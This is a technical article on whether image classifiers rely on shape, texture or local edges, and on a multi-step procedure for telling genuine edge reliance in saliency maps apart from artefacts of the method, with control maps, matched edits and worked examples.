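| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Swin | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

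Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and that modern training greatly reduces this reliance. The ViT is very similar to the ResNet-50 with modern training, so switching from a convolutional network to a transformer makes less difference than changing how the ResNet-50 is trained.

"Local shape" here includes more than short edges. An edge 20 pixels long often survives inside one piece of the 6 × 6 grid, but an ear or a wheel may not. The large drop for the basic ResNet-50 suggests that it relies on connected structures bigger than the pieces. Shuffling also adds ten straight seams, and the network may respond to these strong false edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that block-like artefacts could affect the results.

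### Matching the strength of the changes

Shuffling may also have reduced accuracy more than smoothing because it was the more destructive change. Burgert and colleagues found that the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape signal, whereas a very similar bilateral filter left 52% of the texture signal.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the changes on one scale. They described every picture by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculated how well those features separated the 16 categories. With J for the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, the damage is

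damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

If J falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. The researchers suppressed texture with an ordinary blur and shape with a smooth distortion that bends the picture without creating seams. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blur than from the distortion, which reverses Burgert and colleagues' ranking.

Jiang and colleagues interpret this as stronger reliance on texture than on shape, but blurring also softens edges, so the networks' sensitivity to it could come from fine texture, sharp contours or both. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, a similar blur reduced the correlation between the brightness gradients of the original and altered pictures to 0.58, while the edge-preserving filter left it at 0.86. The damage scale also depends on the hand-designed features, which may lose different information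 under blurring than a network does.

### Why conflict and suppression tests disagree

A conflict test measures which of two cues a network follows when they disagree, while a suppression test measures how much worse the network does without one of them. Suppose a network gives a class 3 points for matching texture and 2 for matching shape. In a picture with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network follows texture every time.

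Suppose the same network gives an ordinary picture of a cat a score of 5. A filter that removes half of the texture lowers the score to 3.5, and shuffling that removes all of the shape lowers it to 3, so shape seems to matter more. If each change removed half of its cue, the same network would give scores of 3.5 and 4, and texture would seem to matter more.

A classifier's answer can stay the same even when the logit for that answer drops, as with BlockMNIST, the pictures of a digit beside a patch of lines. If the strongest rival class has a logit of 2.5, the answer stays "cat" after every one of these suppressions, although the logit for "cat" drops by as much as 40%.

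Conflict images have further problems. Burgert and colleagues point out that the transferred texture also fills the background, which gives a network more evidence for the texture class than for the shape class. The texture often includes pieces of contour. People in the original experiment also chose their answers by clicking on icons that showed object outlines, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

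*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that the preference score does not measure how often a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same 80% shape preference as one that identifies 80% and 20%. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks classified the conflict images using all 1,000 classes, they identified the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%.

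Kim and colleagues therefore tested the cues separately. They made texture-free pictures of ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and texture pictures of ten others, such as strawberries. A network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/rank for the correct class, so second place counts as 0.5. Texture accounts for 49% of ResNet-50's combined sensitivity to shape and texture, compared with 77% on the conflict images. The exact balance depends on which classes the researchers chose, because they used different classes for each cue.

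A model's preference for shape or texture can change while the picture and the network stay the same. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested the conflict images on vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Most favoured shape over texture, with shape preferences of roughly 53% to 74%. Rewording the question moved the preference to as low as 49% or as high as 72% without greatly affecting accuracy. A single preference score is therefore a poor guide to how much a model depends on outlines.

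*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that training image classifiers with language also made them classify conflict images by shape more often.

### The same edges in a different arrangement

A stricter test of global shape rearranges the patches of an image and leaves the edges inside each patch unchanged. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that show, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model gets credit only if it recognises both, and random guessing among the nine categories would succeed for about 1% of pairs.

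Scores varied widely across the 86 models, even between models with similar accuracy on ImageNet. A standard ViT-B/16 got 23.6% of the pairs right, while SigLIP, a model of the same size trained on images with captions, got 77.8%. DINOv2 also did well, with 61.1% for one version. When Doshi and colleagues allowed each patch in DINOv2 to exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, its score dropped sharply. Allowing exchanges only between more distant patches had little effect. Networks limited to small windows scored near chance.

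These differences don't show up reliably in conflict tests. Training on repainted pictures greatly increased shape preference but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Kim and colleagues found a likely reason. Across classes, networks' success with the shapes in conflict images correlated mainly with their success on edge drawings and hardly with that on silhouettes, so a "shape" answer may come from a few characteristic edges.

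Many recent vision transformers represent more than texture. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) used simple classifiers to separate objects from background based on a transformer's activations. These classifiers generally kept working after the researchers replaced all textures at random. As with the silhouettes, this shows what information the activations contain, but not how much the class score depends on it.

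### Shape without sharp edges

Blurring a picture removes its high frequencies, including fine texture and sharp edges, but leaves large shapes visible. The opposite filter removes gradual changes in brightness but keeps edges and fine texture. If a model uses shape, comparing its results on the two kinds of filtered picture tests whether it also needs sharp edges.

Models differ in how much they rely on edges and outlines. Geirhos and colleagues found that the ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures did better than the normal one on almost every distortion they tried, but worse on blurred images. They suggest this is because the paintings contained unusually many fine details. So a network can strongly prefer shape and still depend on sharp edges.

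*Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports the opposite pattern for Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier. Imagen classified images by shape about as often as people do and matched them on blurred pictures, but did poorly when only the high frequencies remained. The paper suggests that training the model to remove noise from images makes it rely on coarse structure. A saliency map of thin, sharp contours would be suspicious for a model like this, even though the model uses shape.

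### Why adversarial training makes gradient maps clearer

Gradient maps of ordinary classifiers often look like noise, but adversarial training can make objects visible in them without any change to the saliency method. With L for the training error and δ for the small alteration that misleads the network, such training minimises the average of

max L(x + δ), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. For small ε, the worst alteration raises the error by roughly

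ε × Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

So many tiny gradients can add up to a large error. If 100,000 pixel values each have a gradient of 0.01 and ε is 0.01, the error rises by 10. Adversarial training therefore discourages sensitivity to scattered pixels that contribute little to correct classification, which would explain why much of the noise disappears from the map.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) showed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks align with visible features such as edges. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, also describes these gradients as showing recognisable object shapes, while those of standard networks look like noise, but it warns that claims about human-like features rest mostly on looking at pictures. BlockMNIST provides firmer evidence, because the adversarially trained networks' maps highlighted only the digit.

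*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found this effect without adversarial training, using randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by combining its predictions for many noisy copies of a picture. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) found that classifiers trained directly to have gradients that look meaningful to people became more robust.

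More robustness doesn't always give better maps, however. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared gradients with separate estimates of the direction in which a picture would become more typical of real images. On CIFAR-10, the gradients became more similar to these estimates as robustness rose to an intermediate level, then less similar beyond it. The paper suggests that the best-aligned models ignore changes that make a picture unlike any real one, but still respond to changes that turn one realistic picture into another. Excessively robust models also lose some sensitivity to the second kind of change.

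Since the method is the same before and after, the change in the map reflects a change in the network. Much of the noise in an ordinary gradient map therefore reflects the network's real sensitivity to tiny changes, not errors in computing the gradient. But a clearer outline doesn't mean that the network recognises objects by their global shape. In Doshi and colleagues' experiment, stronger adversarial training raised shape preference on conflict images but did not change the anagram score. Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training did not increase sensitivity to shape or texture.

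### What to expect before looking at a map

It is reasonable to start by assuming that a convolutional network trained on everyday photographs relies considerably on local edges, whether in an animal's fur, around its eyes or along its contour. Blurring those edges should change the logit. Modern training and large vision transformers make predictions less fragile, but the models still need local structure. Even CLIP lost about a quarter of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled small pieces of the picture.

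It is much less certain that classifiers rely on an object's complete outline. This is plausible for models such as DINOv2 and SigLIP, which do well on anagrams, but doubtful for many networks trained only on ImageNet labels. None of these experiments shows that the outer contour matters more than edges inside the object, and Baker and colleagues suspect that the networks they tested did not distinguish between the two. A map that marks edges all over a dog therefore fits the evidence better than one that marks only its outline.

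The cues a classifier relies on also depend on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on medical and satellite images. On the medical datasets, removing colour reduced performance most consistently, except for chest X-rays, which have no colour. The satellite networks depended more on texture and less on local shape than networks trained on everyday photographs. An outline highlighted in a saliency map therefore needs more experimental support when it surrounds a skin lesion or a field than when it surrounds a dog.

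## How can one tell a model's reliance on edges from an artefact of the method?

To find out whether a particular network uses the outline that a saliency map highlights, one has to measure the map, control maps and the network itself, because a given network may not behave as classifiers usually do. The five steps below provide these measurements. Most of the steps have published precedents, but the combination is new, and nobody has yet measured how often it gives the right answer.

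It helps to first write down what each explanation predicts, as Clark and colleagues did for their watermarks. If the network relies heavily on edges, damaging them should lower the logit more than damaging an equal area elsewhere. If the method or the architecture causes the emphasis on edges, the map of a network that has learned nothing should highlight them about as strongly as the trained network's map does. Both predictions can hold for the same map, so each needs its own test.

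The procedure tests for a misleading feature that somebody already suspects. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) points out that finding one nobody has thought of is harder.

### Step 1: Measure the map

One can start with a few hundred correctly classified pictures, with object outlines if possible, and divide each object into an edge band and the remaining interior. The band extends a few pixels to either side of every edge. One can then calculate the band's share of the object's area, its share of the object's raw absolute score, and the Gini coefficient of those scores. Restricting the calculation to the object excludes background edges. Repeating it for the whole picture shows whether much of the score lies outside the object.

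Quantitative tests are safer than visual inspection, because people judge classifiers poorly from saliency maps. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for dog-breed classifiers. On a scale from 1 to 5, a classifier that had learned to use misleading backgrounds got median ratings of 2 or 3, depending on the saliency method, and a normal one got 3 or 4. Some participants still recommended the faulty classifier for sale.

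### Step 2: Compare it with control maps

An edge share of 60% means little without a comparison. The first control rearranges the saliency map's scores according to an edge filter's output. The pixel with the highest output gets the highest score, the pixel with the next highest output gets the next highest score, and so on. If four pixels have saliency scores of 9, 5, 1 and 0 and filter values of 10, 80, 0 and 320, the control map is 1, 5, 0 and 9. The two maps have the same Gini coefficient because they differ only in where the scores are. The control's edge share is what the saliency map would have if it followed edge strength perfectly. Shuffling the scores at random gives a lower benchmark, with an edge share close to the band's share of the area.

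Matching the scores matters because some measures reward a particular distribution of scores, regardless of where they lie in the image. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) made a map with a value of 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. They tested it on a common measure that multiplies the image by the map and records the fall in class probability. This useless map did about as well as real ones.

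The second control applies the same saliency method to an untrained network with the same architecture, using several sets of random weights, and compares the maps' edge shares as well as their overall similarity. *What Pixels Are Enough?* acknowledges that its maps can resemble an edge filter's output, so it repeats the method with fully randomised networks on 100 ImageNet pictures. The correlation between the original and randomised maps was 0.28, and the intersection over union of their highlighted areas was 0.04. The weights clearly affect which areas the method selects, but neither figure shows whether the randomised networks' maps also favour edges.

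A network trained on unrelated pictures is a useful third control, because it has learned about edges in general but nothing about the classes in question. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues computed maps for small pictures of clothing, using one network trained on clothing and another trained on handwritten digits. The two networks' gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.70 but a rank correlation of almost exactly zero. For guided backpropagation, the figures were 0.81 and 0.51.

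None of these comparisons shows what the trained network uses.

### Step 3: Damage edges and interior equally

The next step tests the network without using the saliency map. It compares two edited copies of each picture, one with the edge band damaged and one with an equal area of the interior damaged. The interior area should also be a band of the same width, because deleting a compact patch removes more information than deleting thin or scattered pieces. The measurements for each copy are the target class's logit and its lead over the highest logit among the other classes. The lead is needed because an edit may lower all the logits by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

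Any fill used to replace removed pixels can affect the result. A flat colour redraws the outline it was meant to remove. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) notes that for classes such as obelisks and sunglasses, whose real colour is close to that of the mask, the mask's shape reveals much about the class. A blur hardly changes a smooth interior. It is therefore best to use at least three fills, for example a blur, ROAD's weighted average of neighbouring pixels, and pixels copied from elsewhere in the picture. If the area that matters more differs between fills, the test doesn't settle whether the model relies on edges or the method exaggerates them.

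Each edit also needs a check that it damaged the intended feature. Burgert and colleagues checked their filters with two measures of fine detail and two of edge structure. A similar check would show, for instance, whether a blur meant for the edge band had spread into the fur beside it.

The two edits may change the pixels by different amounts. With x̃ for the edited picture, the drop per unit of pixel change is

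D = (S(x) − S(x̃)) / Σᵢ |xᵢ − x̃ᵢ|

Suppose damaging the edges changes the pixels by a total of 500 and lowers the logit by 1.0, while damaging the interior changes them by 1,500 and lowers it by 3.0. The interior seems to matter three times as much, but D, the drop in the logit per unit of pixel change, is 0.002 in both cases. This division assumes that the logit responds in proportion to the pixel change, which is often wrong for large edits. A better approach is to adjust the strength of the edits until the total changes match, after which D can correct for any small differences that remain.

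Edits that change pixels by the same amount may not remove the same amount of information about the class. When Jiang and colleagues shifted pictures sideways by five pixels, two standard measures of how well edges are preserved fell sharply, although anyone could still recognise the objects. Edits can also be matched on their damage scale, which measures how well a fixed set of features still separates the classes. A conclusion is more convincing if it holds whether edits are matched by pixel change or by this scale.

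In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) combined damage with an edge control. They studied a network that detects AI-generated photographs, deleted the areas that each saliency map ranked highest and measured the effect on the logit. They accepted a map only if deleting its areas had more effect than deleting those chosen by the best of three controls: random noise, a blob in the centre and an edge map. *Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) damaged outlines directly and found that removing 10% of a polygon's contour sharply reduced the accuracy of every network tested. Comparing an edge band with an interior band of the same width and area appears to be new.

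### Step 4: Train two classifiers with known cues

One should also test the saliency method on networks whose cues are known. Each training picture contains a thin circle or square with a round patch of stripes or dots in the middle, and all four combinations are equally common. One network learns to name the outline and another learns to name the texture. The patch must always be round, because if its shape matched the outline, the first network could use the patch to name the outline. Both networks should have the same architecture as the classifier under investigation.

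An edge filter gives the same output for both networks because they receive the same pictures. Any consistent difference between their saliency maps must therefore come from what they learned. If a method gives the line 70% of the score for the outline network and 15% for the texture network, it passes. If it gives 48% and 45%, it can hardly distinguish a network that uses outlines from one that ignores them. (These percentages are invented.)

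Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, used the same design with photographs. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, then trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. The next table shows how they checked which cue each network used.

| Test pictures | Object network's accuracy | Scene network's accuracy |
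|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

They also trained a series of scene networks, varying how useful a pasted dog was as a clue to the scene. Grad-CAM's score for the dog closely followed how useful the dog was. With guided backpropagation, the score hardly changed and the dog's edges stayed visible throughout, which is the kind of failure this step is meant to find.

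*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting shapes and textures, using either the shape or the texture as the label. Both networks could learn to classify by shape, so it is realistic to train a classifier that relies on outlines, even with architectures that often rely on texture.

Checking that a network can use a cue isn't enough, because it may also have learned another one. In the 2020 debugging study, the researchers put all birds in front of sky and all dogs in front of bamboo. Their network classified 97% of the empty backgrounds correctly, and they treated the background as the correct area for a map to highlight. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a network trained on the same data could also do well on the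 animals alone. A map that highlighted the animals might therefore have been right.

Their remedy is to make the original labels unreliable before adding the new cue. In a task with two classes, each picture keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the other one. Without the added cue, a network's expected accuracy can then be at most

max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the animal in a picture is unrelated to the new label, so a network can do no better than guess. The researchers then add a cue, such as a watermark, to pictures with one of the new labels. If the network labels 190 of 200 test pictures correctly, it must be using the watermark, because guessing would almost never do so well. Outlines can be tested in the same way, for example by drawing a round or square frame around each animal according to its new label.

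Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species with five kinds of added cue, and 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, nearly all of the map's score should fall in the altered area, but none of the five saliency methods achieved this consistently. The best, SHAP, put an average of 69% of its score there when the area covered 40% of the picture. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a network can use either. A network may similarly recognise a circle by its missing corners, so in the test with circles and squares, the line's share should include every position where either outline could appear.

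They recommend such a "dry run" before anyone analyses the real model. If the method fails the dry run, its map of the real classifier is poor evidence, but the results of damaging the edges and the interior remain valid. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the real classifier's task is harder than telling circles from squares.

### Step 5: Repeat the measurements and report intervals

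A single picture or a single set of random weights can give a misleading result. Subtracting the drop from damaging the interior from the drop from damaging the edges gives one difference per picture, and these differences can be averaged. A bootstrap gives an interval for this average. Thousands of times, it draws a new sample from the original pictures, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval.

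Similar pictures shouldn't count as separate evidence. Kuturin and colleagues had 368 edited photographs of only 217 scenes, so they resampled whole scenes. Five photographs of one dog on one lawn should likewise count as a single scene.

When testing one finished classifier, its weights stay fixed, and only the untrained networks and the control classifiers need several random seeds. Questions about an architecture or a training procedure also require several training runs of the main network. Using several saliency methods helps too, unless they are near duplicates like gradient times input and the basic rule of relevance propagation. Testing many methods or areas produces some apparent differences by chance. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, correct for this when they compare the average scores of parts such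 as eyes, ears and legs over 100 pictures per class.

An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that there is no difference. The network may barely respond to anything in the pictures, which leaves little for a saliency map to explain. In Kuturin and colleagues' study, for example, the first repaired detector called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and no map of it beat random noise. With a detector that reacted more to the edits, 12 of 17 maps beat random noise on edited photographs and eight did so on fully generated ones.

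Existing software covers some of these measurements. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review, describes Quantus, a toolkit by Hedström and colleagues that sorts its measures into six groups: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic tests. The complexity measures suit the first step, and the randomisation tests the second. The control classifiers and the edits to edge and interior bands will generally need custom code.

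### A worked diagnosis

The numbers in the next table are invented. The two edits change the pixels by the same total amount, so their logit drops are directly comparable.

| Measurement | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the edge band | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Score in the edge band | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Same, for an untrained network | 55% | 55% | 22% |
| Score in an interior band of equal area | 20% | 20% | 30% |
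| Logit drop, edges damaged | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Logit drop, interior damaged | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Over-emphasis ratio | 9 | 1 | 0.22 |

The last row compares the map's emphasis with the network's response. With A for the score in a band and D for the logit drop,

over-emphasis ratio = (A for edges / A for interior) / (D for edges / D for interior)

In case 1, the map gives the edges three times as much score as the interior, but damaging the edges has only a third of the effect of damaging the interior, so the ratio is 3 ÷ ⅓ = 9. The network uses edges somewhat, since damaging them lowers the logit by 1.0, but the map overstates their importance. Most of this emphasis appears without any learning, which may explain the overstatement. The edge share is 30 percentage points above the band's share of the area in the untrained network, and 35 points above it in the trained one.

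Case 2 has the same map, but the logit drops are reversed. The ratio is 1, so the map's emphasis on edges is fair. But the untrained network still puts 55% of the score on edges, so the map would probably have looked similar if the network had relied on the interior. The evidence that this network relies on edges comes from the damaged pictures, and the map adds little.

In case 3, the network relies mainly on edges and the map understates them. A coarse method such as Grad-CAM could produce this result because it can't resolve a thin band.

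The ratio is a rough guide, and no study has established a cut-off for it. It is meaningless if either edit raises the logit. Even for a good method, the quantities it compares needn't match exactly. For a gradient map, the weakest edits give the fairest test. Adding up the signed scores in each band also helps, because absolute scores hide any cancellation.

The next table gives the verdict for each combination of reliance and emphasis.

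| | The map favours edges | The map doesn't favour edges |
|---|---|---|
| **Damaging edges has more effect than damaging the interior** | The emphasis is fair. If an untrained network gives the same edge share, the map isn't good evidence of the reliance. | The map understates the edges. Check its resolution. |
| **Damaging edges has less effect** | The map overstates the edges. A similar edge share for an untrained network points to the method or the architecture. | The emphasis is fair, though the network may still use edges a little. |

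In the lower left cell, an untrained network may also have a much lower edge share than the trained one. The map then responds to learning but exaggerates its effect. The control classifiers can show whether the method exaggerates outlines in general.

### Keeping, deleting and moving small groups of pixels

A similar procedure works for a map that highlights a few scattered pixels. It uses three edits, each with a control group of the same size and arrangement, such as the same dots shifted to another part of the picture:

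- **Keep** the group and mask everything else, to test whether it is sufficient.
- **Delete** the group and leave the rest, to test whether the network depends on it when the whole picture is present.
- **Move** the group into a picture of another class, to test whether the evidence travels with it.

| Keep | Delete | Move | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit stays high | Logit falls | New picture's logit for the original class rises | The network relies strongly on the group. |
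| Logit stays high | Hardly any change | New picture's logit for the original class rises | The group is sufficient, but the picture contains other evidence. |
| Logit falls | Logit falls | Hardly any change | The network uses the group together with its surroundings. |
| Logit falls | Hardly any change | Hardly any change | The map overstates the group. |

In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) made a network that fits the first row. They changed one pixel in every CIFAR-10 training picture, using a fixed position and an extreme colour for each class. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures classified 99.97% of them correctly, but only 15.48% of the same pictures without the change. The altered pixels barely affected a network trained on clean pictures, which still classified 99.52% correctly.

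They also transferred the pixel changes to randomly chosen pictures. The first network then gave the class that belonged to the pixel in 72.43% of cases, and the clean network did so in 9.82%, about the level of chance. The transfer added the original change in value to the existing colour, so the pixel often ended up with a slightly different colour, which may be why the rate wasn't higher than 72.43%.

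Such a network would be a good control for maps with isolated dots. A sound pixel-level method should give the altered pixel a high score. It may also highlight the positions that belong to the other nine classes, because the absence of an altered pixel there is informative too. The same dots should mostly disappear for the network trained on clean pictures.

### What stays ambiguous

**Redundancy** can hide reliance. If the outline and the fur are each enough to identify the dog, damaging either one changes little.

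Damaging the edges and the interior together shows whether the network can use one in place of the other. Suppose the logit is 10.0 for the intact picture, 9.8 with the edges damaged, 9.7 with the interior damaged and 3.0 with both damaged. Damaging the edges lowers the logit by 0.2 if the interior is intact and by 9.7 − 3.0 = 6.7 if the interior is already damaged. The average is 3.45, and the same calculation for the interior gives 3.55. These averages are Shapley values, which add up to the total drop of 7.0. Zhou and colleagues use the same formula with accuracy in place of the logit. By this measure the two areas are about equally important, although damaging either one alone barely lowers the logit.

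Whatever fill is used, the altered picture can look unfamiliar to the model, and this alone can lower the logit. Altering a band of equal size in a plain part of the background gives a rough estimate of this effect. If that lowers the logit by 0.9, a drop of 1.0 from altering the edges is weak evidence that the model relies on them. But the background may contain real evidence for the class, so it is not always right to subtract its effect.

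**Edges shared by the object and the background** are even harder to test. A white dog on a dark lawn has a strong outline. Placing the same dog in front of a white wall removes most of the outline without changing any of the dog's pixels. If the logit falls, the network may have relied on the outline or the grass. Replacing the grass everywhere except in a narrow strip around the dog keeps the outline, but creates a new edge where the strip ends.

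The same problem arises when software assigns a saliency map's scores to objects. Hinns and Martens widened their outlines of body parts by two pixels because the highest scores tended to lie on the borders and the outlines were often too tight. For a square object 50 pixels wide, this adds 416 background pixels, or 17% of the object's area. If a map's scores are concentrated on the contour, those few pixels can determine whether the object or the background seems more important. Reporting the contour as a separate area is safer.
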